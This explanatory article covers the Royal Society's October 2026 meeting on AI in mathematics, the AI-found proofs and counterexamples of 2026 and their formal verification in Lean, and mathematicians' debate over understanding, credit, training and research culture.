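# Golden age or end of human mathematics: the debate over values at the Royal Society's October 2026 meeting on AI

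## What was the Royal Society meeting, and why was it called?

*Mathematics in the Age of AI* was a meeting at the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's academy of sciences, in London on 29 October 2026. More than 300 mathematicians and others came in person, and at least 700 more followed online. Two Oxford mathematicians, Ben Green and Jon Keating, organised it. Both are Fellows (elected members) of the Royal Society, and Keating is one of its vice-presidents. They wanted to discuss how AI is affecting mathematics. Since May, AI systems had been solving problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

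Green told the audience at the start, "There's the potential for a golden age of mathematics ..." Marianne Freiberger and Rachel Thomas quoted the remark in *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026), published in the online mathematics magazine Plus Maths six days after the event.

Speakers and panellists discussed the use of AI in finding and checking proofs, the place of human understanding, and the consequences for publishing, professional recognition, research culture and people at the start of their careers. This list comes from the Royal Society's introduction to its summary of the meeting, which Richard DeMillo reprinted in a blog post, Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026). Press reports name few of the people who spoke. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of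 Imperial College London, a specialist in computer-checked proof, gave a presentation. Three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, awarded every four years to mathematicians under 40, attended, according to the British newspaper The Observer, as reported in Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026). Infobae also gives the views of Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, Ana Caraiani of Imperial College, and the Fields medallist Martin Hairer. It does not say that any of the three spoke at the meeting, and they may have been talking to The Observer.

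Plus Maths attributes the meeting to recent events in mathematics generally, while Infobae attributes it to OpenAI's publication of several hundred results in early October. If Infobae is right, Green and Keating had about three weeks to arrange everything. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek retelling of a Guardian article, describes the meeting as hastily called, which fits that timeline. Keating told the Guardian that the October papers had felt like a flood, with too many across too many fields at once.

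### Open problems, proofs and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof or a counterexample. A proof is an argument that derives a statement from accepted assumptions in steps that a reader can check one at a time. A small example illustrates both and leads to the first of the year's big results.

Put some points on a sheet of paper and count the pairs that lie exactly one unit apart. Three points can give three such pairs, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four points make six pairs. Can all six be one unit apart? An afternoon of failed attempts would make anyone doubt it, but failed attempts prove nothing. This does:

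- Suppose all six pairs are one unit apart, and pick two of the points, A and B.
- Each of the other two points is one unit from A and one unit from B, so it lies on the circle of radius one around A and also on the circle of radius one around B.
- Those circles cross in exactly two places, on opposite sides of the line AB, so the other two points must sit at the two crossings.
- The crossings are √3 apart, or about 1.73 units, and not one unit. The supposition was false.

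So four points give at most five such pairs, and the arrangement in the proof gives five. In 1946, Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for the problems he posed, asked how many such pairs n points can give, however large n is. He knew that a suitably scaled square grid gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs, where c is a fixed positive number. The term c/log log n shrinks toward zero as n grows, so the count rises only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, and for eighty years nobody could prove this or find a counterexample.

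Lean is a programming language in which a person or a machine can write a proof that a computer checks step by step. To put the four-point argument into Lean, somebody types the statement (any four distinct points in the plane have at most five pairs at distance one) and then every step of the proof, including the fact about where the circles cross. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and the steps it has already accepted. When the whole file passes, the statement is a theorem, and mathematicians call the checked proof a formal proof.

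Lean checks only the statement that somebody typed. If the author had typed "at most six" by mistake, Lean would have accepted a proof of that too, since four points have only six pairs, and the proof would have been valid but worthless. In a long proof, the mistake may be in a definition hundreds of lines away from the theorem. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford symposium brings together Fields medalists and AI researchers* (2026) reported that Leo de Moura, co-founder of Lean, told mathematicians at the spring event that checking whether statements and definitions capture what a paper intends would remain a human job. Buzzard pointed out at the same event that existing libraries of formal mathematics lack much of the subject, so an AI system often has to write new definitions and may get them wrong.

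### The results, from May to November

In May 2026 a model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released to the public disproved Erdős's conjecture. It produced an infinite family of arrangements that beat the earlier best by a factor of a fixed power of n, which mathematicians call a polynomial improvement (Alberto, *The Month AI Conquered Math*, 2026). The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon had called the question "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. Within a week human researchers had adapted the core of the argument to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reported.

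In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions, working over a weekend with the company's model Claude Fable. According to the conjecture, any system of polynomial formulas that passes a certain simple test can be undone by other polynomial formulas. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten more open problems, found by an internal version of its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten at roughly $2,000 at the company's public prices. OpenAI supplied a Lean certificate for each solution.

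The Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions, followed on 8 September. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. According to Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'*, OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents, which solved it in 88 hours. Mint's *AI's mathematics blitz pushes science into strange new territory* noted that only one of the seven had been solved before, and not by a machine.

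OpenAI published its Navier-Stokes proof as a paper and a Lean file, but on 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the two contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem looks safe, but the Lean certificate doesn't cover the argument in the paper, and the paper doesn't explain why the certified proof works. Hindustan Times connects the episode with Buzzard's complaint at the Royal Society that the AI companies are doing only part of the job.

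On the night of 6 October, OpenAI published the results of a much larger run. In *New Math from OpenAI*, the blogger thezvi (2026) counted 722 manuscripts, or 719 after three withdrawals, in 372 families. A single internal model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from one standard prompt, and had used an average of three hours of computing per solution. If each family represents one problem, the model solved about one in eleven of these problems, which specialists had failed to settle. The results included a method of multiplying large n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps and a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

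The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed. The zeros that matter lie in a vertical strip of the plane between 0 and 1, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that they all lie on its center line. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that they are all at least a fixed distance from the strip's right-hand edge. Before October, mathematicians could prove only that there are no zeros in a margin along that edge that keeps getting thinner farther up the strip.

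Outlets give different figures for the October release, and some overstate it. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes the 372 results as proofs or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified. Infobae gives 377 problems near the top of its article and more than 370 further down. Retellings of the Guardian's article give 300, which may be a rounded figure or the count of verified results. The best-supported number is 372, because it matches how the files are grouped, while no published source explains 377. Infobae also overstates the difficulty of the problems by ranking all 377 among the hardest in mathematics. The count that thezvi cites is smaller but still astonishing, with 90 of the 500 most important open problems among them.

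On 26 October, three days before the meeting, OpenAI announced three more results. The first was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The conjecture grew out of a puzzle about turning a needle around in as little space as possible, and mathematicians had settled it only up to three dimensions. The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third concerned Yang-Mills theory, which is part of the mathematical basis of particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists in the mathematical sense. It left the 1,147-page proof with a committee of five physicists, who had not released it when the meeting opened in London.

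Three weeks after the meeting on 29 October, Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics. The proof, released on 20 November, is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed it the next day. Keating called it "several orders of magnitude more shocking" than the quasi-Riemann result, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). Buzzard, who helped to verify it, said that mathematicians now knew the proof was correct without knowing what the proof was. The Guardian's article on the meeting appeared in late November, so the mathematicians it quotes were speaking after the proof, which nobody in the audience on 29 October had known was coming.

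### Green's other warning

Green, who used the phrase "golden age", had helped to raise an alarm about the pace of AI six weeks earlier. On 16 September, 42 mathematicians among the Royal Society's fellows and foreign members wrote to its president, Paul Nurse, expressing "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI". Green announced the letter the same day in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (2026), a post on the blog of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles. Tao supported the letter but could not sign it because of past collaborations with AI companies.

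The signatories wrote that AI models now work at the level of the best human mathematicians in many parts of the subject, and have a significant chance of surpassing that level within a similarly short time. They argued that systems this good at mathematics are probably about as good in other technical domains, including cybersecurity, control of autonomous weapons, biological and chemical agents, and targeted misinformation. They warned that it may be too late to act by the time the danger is obvious to the public. "We believe this is an emergency," they concluded, and asked the Royal Society to carry that view to government and the media. Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'* later reported almost 200 signatures.

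The first step of the argument is better supported than the second. The signatories are about the best witnesses there are to what AI can do in mathematics, and Green relies on this expertise when arguing that people who suspect hype from the companies can ask mathematicians, who can check the results independently. The step to weapons and pathogens is an inference, as the signatories acknowledged by writing "highly likely". A model can test a proof in Lean at once and try again, whereas a laboratory experiment takes time and materials, so skill at proofs need not bring equal skill at experiments. The signatories' case for urgency requires them to be right about only some of the domains on the list.

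The September letter was about danger to humanity, whereas the October meeting was about the future of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* describes a separate letter from around the same time, in which more than two dozen Fields medallists attacked the AI industry's conduct in mathematics. The September letter shows that Green, who offered mathematicians a golden age, also thought the technology behind it was moving dangerously fast.

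### What came out of it, and how good the record is

Plus Maths introduced the event as one where mathematicians would decide how to respond to AI, but they did not reach a decision. According to Infobae, The Observer reported no joint statement and no date for further talks with the companies. This is a secondhand account of a single newspaper's report, but the Royal Society's own summary is consistent with it. The summary, dated 16 November, gives some of the main points and the range of views on how mathematics may change and how mathematicians might respond. It comes with a warning that it is "not intended as a verbatim record". The Society also put a recording online.

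The sources agree on the date, the organisers and the number of people in the room, but differ on the size of the online audience. Plus Maths reports over 750, while the Guardian, as retold in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports 700. The difference is unimportant, since people join and leave a stream and one of the figures may be rounded. VietNamNet's *Nước mắt nhà toán học sau 'cơn bão' lời giải từ AI*, which also retells the Guardian's report, makes a more serious error by calling the meeting closed, when hundreds of people watched online and a recording was made public afterwards.

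The Guardian's article opens with the meeting and then moves to interviews with Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney, Nestor Guillen of New York University and the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin. Neither the Greek nor the Vietnamese version places any of the four at the meeting. Guillen's remark that "Problem solving is not going to go away", quoted in The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, is therefore evidence of his view in late November, not of what the Royal Society heard in October. The Week also gives 250,000 pages as the length of the Riemann proof in code, while Hindustan Times says that Claude's description of the proof in ordinary language, which Alpöge decided not to publish, ran to more than a quarter of a million pages. Both may be true, since the code's 17 million lines would fill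 250,000 pages at 68 lines to the page.

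## Why might AI bring a golden age of mathematics?

"Golden age" can mean that people and machines prove many more theorems, that people understand mathematics better, or that more people become able to do research. Proving many more theorems might not improve anyone's understanding.

The Irish Times column *A golden age of mathematics may be at hand* (August 2026) is mainly about theorems. The columnist expects many open questions to fall in the next few years and leaves open whether anyone will be able to follow the proofs. Keating cares about understanding. Infobae, citing The Observer, reports his view that AI can bring a golden age only if the companies disclose their results in full, so that mathematicians can check them and learn from them. OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof, which a committee was still holding when the meeting opened, did not meet that condition. The hope that AI will open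 research to more people rests on experiences like that of Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University. He told Understanding AI that to use tools from an unfamiliar area, he once had to read a 500-page textbook that might turn out to be irrelevant, and that AI now points him to the results he needs. Green's opening sentence would fit any of these three meanings of a golden age.

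The optimists' best argument is that AI proofs can improve mathematicians' understanding. Some conjectures stay open because nobody with the right knowledge has had a reason to try the right approach. An AI model can draw on much of the literature and keep working on an idea that a specialist would drop as unpromising. When it succeeds, mathematicians can learn from the proof what they had missed and try the idea on other problems, and in May 2026 all of this happened in less than two weeks.

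### What the AI found about unit distances

Erdős used the fact that two circles of radius one cross in at most two points to show that n points have at most about n^(3/2) pairs at distance one. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the limit to about n^(4/3), which is still the best known. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is below n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero once n is large enough, and he eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

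OpenAI's model proved that, for some fixed ε above zero, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points in the plane with at least n^(1+ε) pairs at distance one (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the paper cited here, contains a shortened proof and comments from each of its nine authors.

Erdős's square grid has many pairs of points one unit apart because some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways. For instance, 65 is 1 + 64 and also 16 + 49, so a point deep inside a grid has 16 grid points at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all 16 one unit away. Numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways give each point more neighbours, but they are larger and need a larger grid, which is why Erdős gained so little.

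The new construction starts from the same arithmetic. It treats each point of the plane as a complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The prime 101 then factors as (10 + i)(10 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (99 + 20i)/101, which lies one unit from zero because 99² + 20² = 101². Adding this number to any point moves the point by one unit. A set of points has many unit distances if many such moves lead from one of its points to another.

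To get more moves, the model used number fields, which are larger number systems built by adding solutions of polynomial equations to the ordinary fractions. In a well-chosen field, 101 splits into f mirror-image pairs of factors, where f can be as large as one likes. Each pair gives k + 1 ways to divide k factors between its two members, so there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Only some of them lead to usable moves, but this reduces the count by at most a factor of r^(2f) for a fixed number r. If k is large enough, the number of moves still grows exponentially with f.

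The points come from a bounded region of the field, flattened onto the plane. There are n points, with n at most B^f, and the average point has at least b^f others at distance one, where B and b are larger than 1 and stay fixed as f grows. Since b^f = (B^f)^(log b / log B), the average point has at least n^(log b / log B) neighbours, a fixed power of n, which contradicts Erdős's conjecture.

This works only if the numbers in the field don't spread out too thinly as f grows. The model used a much older result by Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich, who showed how to build infinite towers of fields with that property. The model's proof used many primes. Will Sawin of Princeton noticed after reading it that one was enough, so the version with the single prime 101 is a human simplification. The shortened proof raises the exponent by about 6 × 10^−38. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of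 the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) reports that Sawin later raised the exponent to 1.014114, which is still far below 4/3.

Several of the nine mathematicians explain why people had missed the construction. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, points out that the discoverer had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove something Erdős believed, think other number fields worth exploring, and know the theory of infinite towers. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July, had looked for a counterexample using fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow but found that intimidating. Sawin adds that any fixed field of the natural kind gives essentially the same count as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried one field after another would have seen no improvement and no reason to go on.

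Melanie Matchett Wood's comment is the most useful one for the optimists. She believes the same experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent studying the AI's. But nobody had a reason to assemble them. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto similarly says that mathematicians pick a few questions out of curiosity, while AI systems work through whole lists of problems. If Wood and Litt are right, mathematics contains many results that people could understand at once but would never have looked for.

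### From distances to sums and products

Adding the numbers from 1 to 10 in pairs, with a number allowed to pair with itself, gives 19 different sums, while multiplying them in pairs gives 42 different products. The powers of two from 1 to 512 give 55 sums and 19 products. The sum-product conjecture generalises this pattern. For a large finite set A, at least one of the two counts should be close to the square of the size of A, meaning at least |A|^(2−ε) for any fixed ε above zero.

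In Academica's *Human-led AI may create a "golden age of mathematics"*, Trefor Bazett of the University of Victoria cites the disproof of the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, about a week after the AI's result, as evidence that human-led AI may bring a golden age. In *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026) took from the AI the idea of using number fields of ever larger degree (roughly, the number of dimensions of the field), but their construction was their own and needed much less number theory. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board early on, and it suggested one short lemma.

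They proved that for some fixed c above zero there are arbitrarily large finite sets A of real numbers with at most |A|^(2−c) sums and at most |A|^(2−c) products. They sketch why c can be about 0.00000087. Each set A consists of all products of a number from a set G and a number from a set P. Multiplying members of G together gives few new numbers, as with powers of two, while P is a box of evenly spread numbers, like the numbers from 1 to 10. Antal Balog and Trevor Wooley had tried the same construction with ordinary numbers, but it beat the obvious bound only by a logarithmic factor. In a field of degree d, the saving and the size of A are both exponential in d, so the saving becomes a fixed power of |A|, as in the unit distance problem.

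The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, which were Erdős's main interest. In October, *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) showed that constructions of this type cannot give a counterexample in any fixed number field. The ordinary fractions form such a field, so disproving the conjecture for whole numbers would take a different type of construction.

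Within four months, other specialists had built on the AI's idea. *More sum-product type counterexamples* (2026), dated June, extends the method to related questions, including one about numbers of the form ab + c. In September, Solymosi (2026) combined the two constructions in *One Arithmetic Gadget, Two Problems* to obtain sets that have both few sums and many unit distances.

### People and machines together

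Marcus du Sautoy, an Oxford mathematician and broadcaster, used AI to disprove a conjecture that his supervisor made in 1986. Like Bloom and Sawin, he is an example of how AI could bring a golden age by helping people with questions they already care about. Tao compared this kind of help to two workers digging, one with a shovel and the other with a pickaxe. "Together we can bore a tunnel," he told Quanta Magazine for *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

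Buzzard also argues for collaboration between people and machines. One practical reason for it is that the libraries of formal mathematics have gaps. The Stanford Daily reported that he said at Stanford that most mathematicians do not help fill them. AI can write the missing material quickly, but people who know the subject have to check it.

Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also won a Fields Medal in July, expects a similar division of labour. He told a press conference that people will come up with theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details, and that people will redefine what counts as a detail as AI improves. Tsimerman doubts this can last. When Understanding AI asked him whether building theories would remain a human strength, he replied that people had said the same about competition problems and then about research. The results since July support Tsimerman's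 view of how fast AI is improving, but they are mostly solutions to problems that people had posed, so they are weaker evidence about whether AI can build new theories.

Everyday uses of AI support a more modest optimism. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that many of his colleagues use it as a powerful search engine. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez got ChatGPT to construct an example with special properties that would have been hard to find even with a computer program, and used it as part of a larger project. Neckrasov pays $200 a month for a tool that fills gaps in his proofs, but he chooses the project and methods himself. Because all three cases involve people who were already trained researchers or well on the way, they are good evidence that AI lets mathematicians work across more of the subject, but weak evidence that it will bring more people into research.

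### Checking what people had already proved

AI can also make old mathematics more reliable. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy x^n + y^n = z^n when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it had a gap that took him and Richard Taylor about a year to close. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. The company reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days.

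The classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite systems of symmetries, was a harder test. The human proof that the list of these groups is complete runs to about 15,000 pages. On 26 October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, finished it in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

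A complete formal proof of a paper's result requires putting every earlier result it relies on into Lean too. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line formal proof of the unit distance theorem that still accepts two older results about towers of fields without proof. The statements of those two results were compared by hand with the published sources. The Fermat and finite simple groups projects matter partly because others can now build on them without taking such results on trust.

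### How far has understanding grown?

Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist and director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics, says in a statement published by the University of Edinburgh that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. The practical test Tao proposed at Stanford is "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions".

The unit distance result passes this test easily. People can now prove it in a few pages, explain why earlier attempts failed, and say where the method is likely to stop working. Sawin tried to extend the method to the minimum number of different distances among n points, which Larry Guth and Nets Katz had nearly determined. He found that each prime helps far less there than in the unit distance problem, too little to offset the loss from working in larger fields.

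Even so, Bloom gives only "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the counterexample to Erdős's conjecture has improved anyone's understanding of discrete geometry. It showed that number theory has much more to contribute to the field than people had suspected. But a proof of the conjecture would probably have required new geometric tools, and the counterexample supplied none. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, first misheard the news as a proof and spent an evening wondering whether it would soon be all over for mathematicians. He was relieved the next day to learn that it was a counterexample, which he could imagine a machine finding without a major new idea. He also bet that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could explain away as needing no such idea, and the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October supports his prediction.

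The formal proofs of Fermat's theorem and the classification add less to mathematicians' understanding. Specialists understood Wiles's argument before AI agents formalized it in Lean. Mathematicians gained certainty from these projects, along with corrections to the classification's published arguments.

The unit distance proof was also unusually easy to learn from. Victor Wang, another of the nine authors, says its short length made checking go smoothly, and that people might have been less willing to put in the time if it had been a bit longer. However, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, Bryna Kra told the Guardian that the AI proofs she has examined bury their ideas. If each of the 372 families in the October release needed nine specialists, as the unit distance result did, there would be 3,348 assignments, many of them for the same few experts. Keating wonders whether mathematics will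 come to resemble particle physics, where hundreds of researchers work together to understand a set of results.

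## What do mathematicians value, and which of it is under threat?

Mathematicians seldom wrote down what they value before AI made Green's warning plausible. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) knew of no official list of the goals of mathematics and offered a partial one that includes solving problems, building theories, understanding the world, sustaining a community, training newcomers, adding to a shared body of knowledge and creating works of lasting beauty. Mathematicians also value truth, the work of finding things out and credit for being first. AI threatens some of these much more than others.

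Truth is the value least under threat. When Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, referees spent years on the paper and still could not certify all of it. Hales then set out to have a computer check the proof, which took about 20 person-years, according to The Indian Express. AI agents can now do comparable jobs in days, as they did with Fermat's Last Theorem. The danger to truth comes from the number of proofs that nobody checks. A sign error in one of the October papers invalidated its argument and a construction that two other papers used, and OpenAI withdrew all three the next day. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but only about 42% of the main results in the release have a Lean proof.

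A correct proof doesn't always explain why its result is true. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time gives 5,050, and every step is easy to check. Pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on gives fifty pairs that each make 101, which also total 5,050. Both arguments are proofs, but the pairing also explains the answer, and anyone who has seen it can add the numbers up to 1,000 in their head. AI can produce both kinds of proof. Specialists reused the idea behind the unit distance result within days, but according to The New Indian Express, Tao said mathematicians had "learned almost nothing mathematically" from the Riemann proof.

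Many mathematicians would also call the pairing argument beautiful. VietNamNet reports that they often spend months polishing a proof until its main idea stands out. There has been less reason for AI systems to do this. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Its proofs passed a formal check but contained redundant and inexplicable steps. People can look for a more beautiful proof once they know a theorem is true, and AI could help them. The science writer Ananyo Bhattacharya, in *AI is revolutionising mathematics*, doubts that many will try, because the prestige goes to whoever proves a theorem first.

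The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero* reports Tao's view that researchers who slowly work out a proof also gain expertise, map the surrounding area and record instructive dead ends, and that AI proofs lose most of this. Akshay Venkatesh, a Fields medallist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, said in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* that the most enjoyable part of research is gaining an intuition for what is true, long before filling in the details. AI may take some of this work away from specialists, but it has also opened some of it to outsiders. Bhattacharya reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur with no advanced training, used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem of Erdős.

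Credit for being first is the most exposed. A young mathematician named Stadlmann published a proof about the gaps between prime numbers, and within days several AI companies announced numerically stronger results, according to Mint's *Learning on the job is crucial for certain professions*. Had she waited a week, she would have received little credit despite her years of training. Kiến Thức's *Nhà toán học hàng đầu phải giấu ý tưởng* reports that some mathematicians have responded by keeping half-finished ideas to themselves, in case a colleague uses AI to complete them first.

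Such secrecy damages the shared literature, and companies that kept their findings private would damage it too. But AI search tools have also found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers, which returns credit to forgotten mathematicians. Klowden and Tao report that after Tao helped record the results of such searches on a website about open problems, the search tools treated those records as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything the first searches had missed.

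AI can help newcomers get into an unfamiliar area faster, as it did for Neckrasov. But it can also do their exercises, so students can hand in its answers without learning how to think. Ravi Vakil of Stanford, president of the American Mathematical Society, told Quanta's audience that the first time a model answers a question is exciting as a milestone, while the first time a student does so is exciting because the student has learned how to think.

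### Thurston's answer to Jaffe and Quinn

Most of these values depend on people understanding the mathematics. William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal in 1982 for work on the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, made understanding the test of success in his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics". The essay was a reply to a proposal about proof and credit.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had published the proposal in a 1993 paper called "Theoretical mathematics". Physicists working on quantum fields and strings were then producing striking mathematical predictions without proofs, and a few mathematicians were announcing theorems with only a sketch of the argument. Jaffe and Quinn compared such speculation to theoretical physics, and proof to the experiments that confirm or refute a theory. They would welcome speculation as a branch of mathematics if the people doing it called their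 claims conjectures, and they wanted to reserve a large share of the credit for whoever supplied the proof. They warned that otherwise a famous mathematician could claim a theorem with only a sketch, and nobody else would have a reason to complete the proof. One of their examples was a theorem of Thurston's about three-dimensional spaces.

Klowden and Tao note that Jaffe and Quinn's proposal met with a largely negative reception. Thurston objected that it took the production of proved theorems as the goal. "We are not trying to meet some abstract production quota," Thurston wrote, and proposed to measure success by whether mathematicians' work helps people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. Thurston's essay lists several ways of thinking about a derivative, including as the slope of a curve, as a speed and as what appears under an ever stronger microscope. These are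 logically equivalent, so a count of theorems would miss the difference, but a person who knows only one of them will miss many uses of the idea. Thurston also recalled the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map and which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in the 1970s with a huge computer calculation. Thurston thought people were unhappy with this proof because they still wanted to understand why the theorem was true, although few really doubted it.

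The essay's most relevant passage today is about Thurston's early career. He worked on foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers like the pages of a book, and proved one major result after another. Within a few years other people were leaving the subject, and advisers were steering students away from it. Colleagues told Thurston, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Good questions remained, but his papers were hard to learn from, and newcomers expected him to solve whatever they tried. In his next subject he put much more effort into lecturing, writing notes and explaining how he thought. He proved fewer theorems than he might have, and a large community formed around the ideas.

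One person's recollection of one field is limited evidence, but it does show that rapid solutions can drive people out of a subject that still has plenty to offer, even with no machine involved. Jaffe and Quinn's point about credit is also more relevant now than its reception would suggest. In 1993 they worried about claims being announced before they were proved. A machine may now produce a proof that nobody yet understands, and whoever then explains it has the same problem as someone who had to complete another mathematician's sketch, because the credit for the result has already been given.

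### How solving came apart from understanding

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, but they find it harder to agree on how well somebody understands a subject or how much an idea has helped. Journals, prize committees and universities therefore rewarded solutions. This worked because hardly anyone could solve an open problem without learning a great deal about it, so rewarding solutions also produced understanding.

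Imagine a doctoral student whose supervisor gives her an open problem that looks within reach of known methods. She spends her first year reading related papers and working through small cases. In the second year the standard method fails, and she takes months to find out why. The reason suggests a new lemma, and by the end of the fourth year she has a proof. Her examiners read a theorem and its proof, but they can safely infer the work and learning behind them, since she had no other way to find the proof. The field has gained a new expert, a lemma that other people can use and some knowledge of where the standard method fails.

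Another student gets the same problem and has access to a model like the one behind the October release. He enters the statement and has a proof the same morning, perhaps with a Lean certificate. He might then study the proof until he understands the subject as well as she does, or he might copy it into his thesis without studying it. The theorem is the same in either case, so the examiners can no longer tell from it which he did.

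Thesis problems are a realistic target for AI. For the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had found but not put online. Tao reports that referees tested four AI systems on them, using models publicly available in late May 2026, and that at least one system gave an acceptable answer to seven of the ten. Each problem required tens to hundreds of dollars of computing. Models have improved a great deal since.

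Some invented numbers illustrate how much evidence of understanding examiners lose when students can use AI. Suppose that, without AI, one in five students who understand an area would solve the problem, compared with one in a thousand of those who don't. A solution then makes the odds that its author understands the area 200 times higher. If AI lets nine in ten students in both groups produce a solution, those odds don't change. Examiners can recover the lost evidence by questioning the student in person. Tao and others want stronger oral examinations, according to Bumiller in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*.

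The problem is worse for a whole profession, because rewards change what people do. If jobs and prizes continue to depend on the number of problems solved, a mathematician who spends a year understanding one proof will fall behind a colleague who publishes twenty without understanding them.

### Tao on goals that used to move together

Tao made this argument at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July. Most of the public debate was about how capable AI would become, so he asked his audience to assume that it would soon manage a reasonable share of research tasks, and to consider what they would then want from mathematics. In the past, he said, mathematicians could pursue one of the goals on his list and expect progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often invented a technique, students learned it, and other people found uses for it.

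Tao expects AI to end this, and cites Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He says generative AI is unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what people meant to measure, because it optimises for output that looks satisfactory. He adds that AI companies profit from achievements they can count and quote.

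Tao first said that mathematicians want to "solve as many problems as possible", then revised this goal four times. He added that somebody must verify the proofs, because the first version would reward wrong ones, and that the proofs need a clear explanation, because a verified proof may be unintelligible. He then added that other mathematicians must absorb the result and use it, because an explanation does little for the subject until they do. Finally, he added that the result should enter the textbooks in its most natural form, with the right proof in place of the first one. Tao thinks this last stage is the slowest and most valuable. He also points out that much of AI's mathematical skill comes from it, because the models learned from theories that people had spent centuries tidying up.

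AI speeds up the first two stages far more than the last two, so proofs accumulate between them. Kiến Thức reports that about a dozen of the problems OpenAI solved came from Tao's own field, and that he had not found time to read all the proofs. More polished writing may help less than expected. Tao learned to think like the analyst Jean Bourgain by struggling through his difficult papers, and still has a page from 1991 with his frustrated notes. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma can alert the reader that something hard is coming. An AI-written proof can make the routine and difficult steps look equally easy. Klowden and Tao call such proofs "odorless", because experienced mathematicians rely on a sense of smell to tell which steps an argument depends on and whether a small error could invalidate it.

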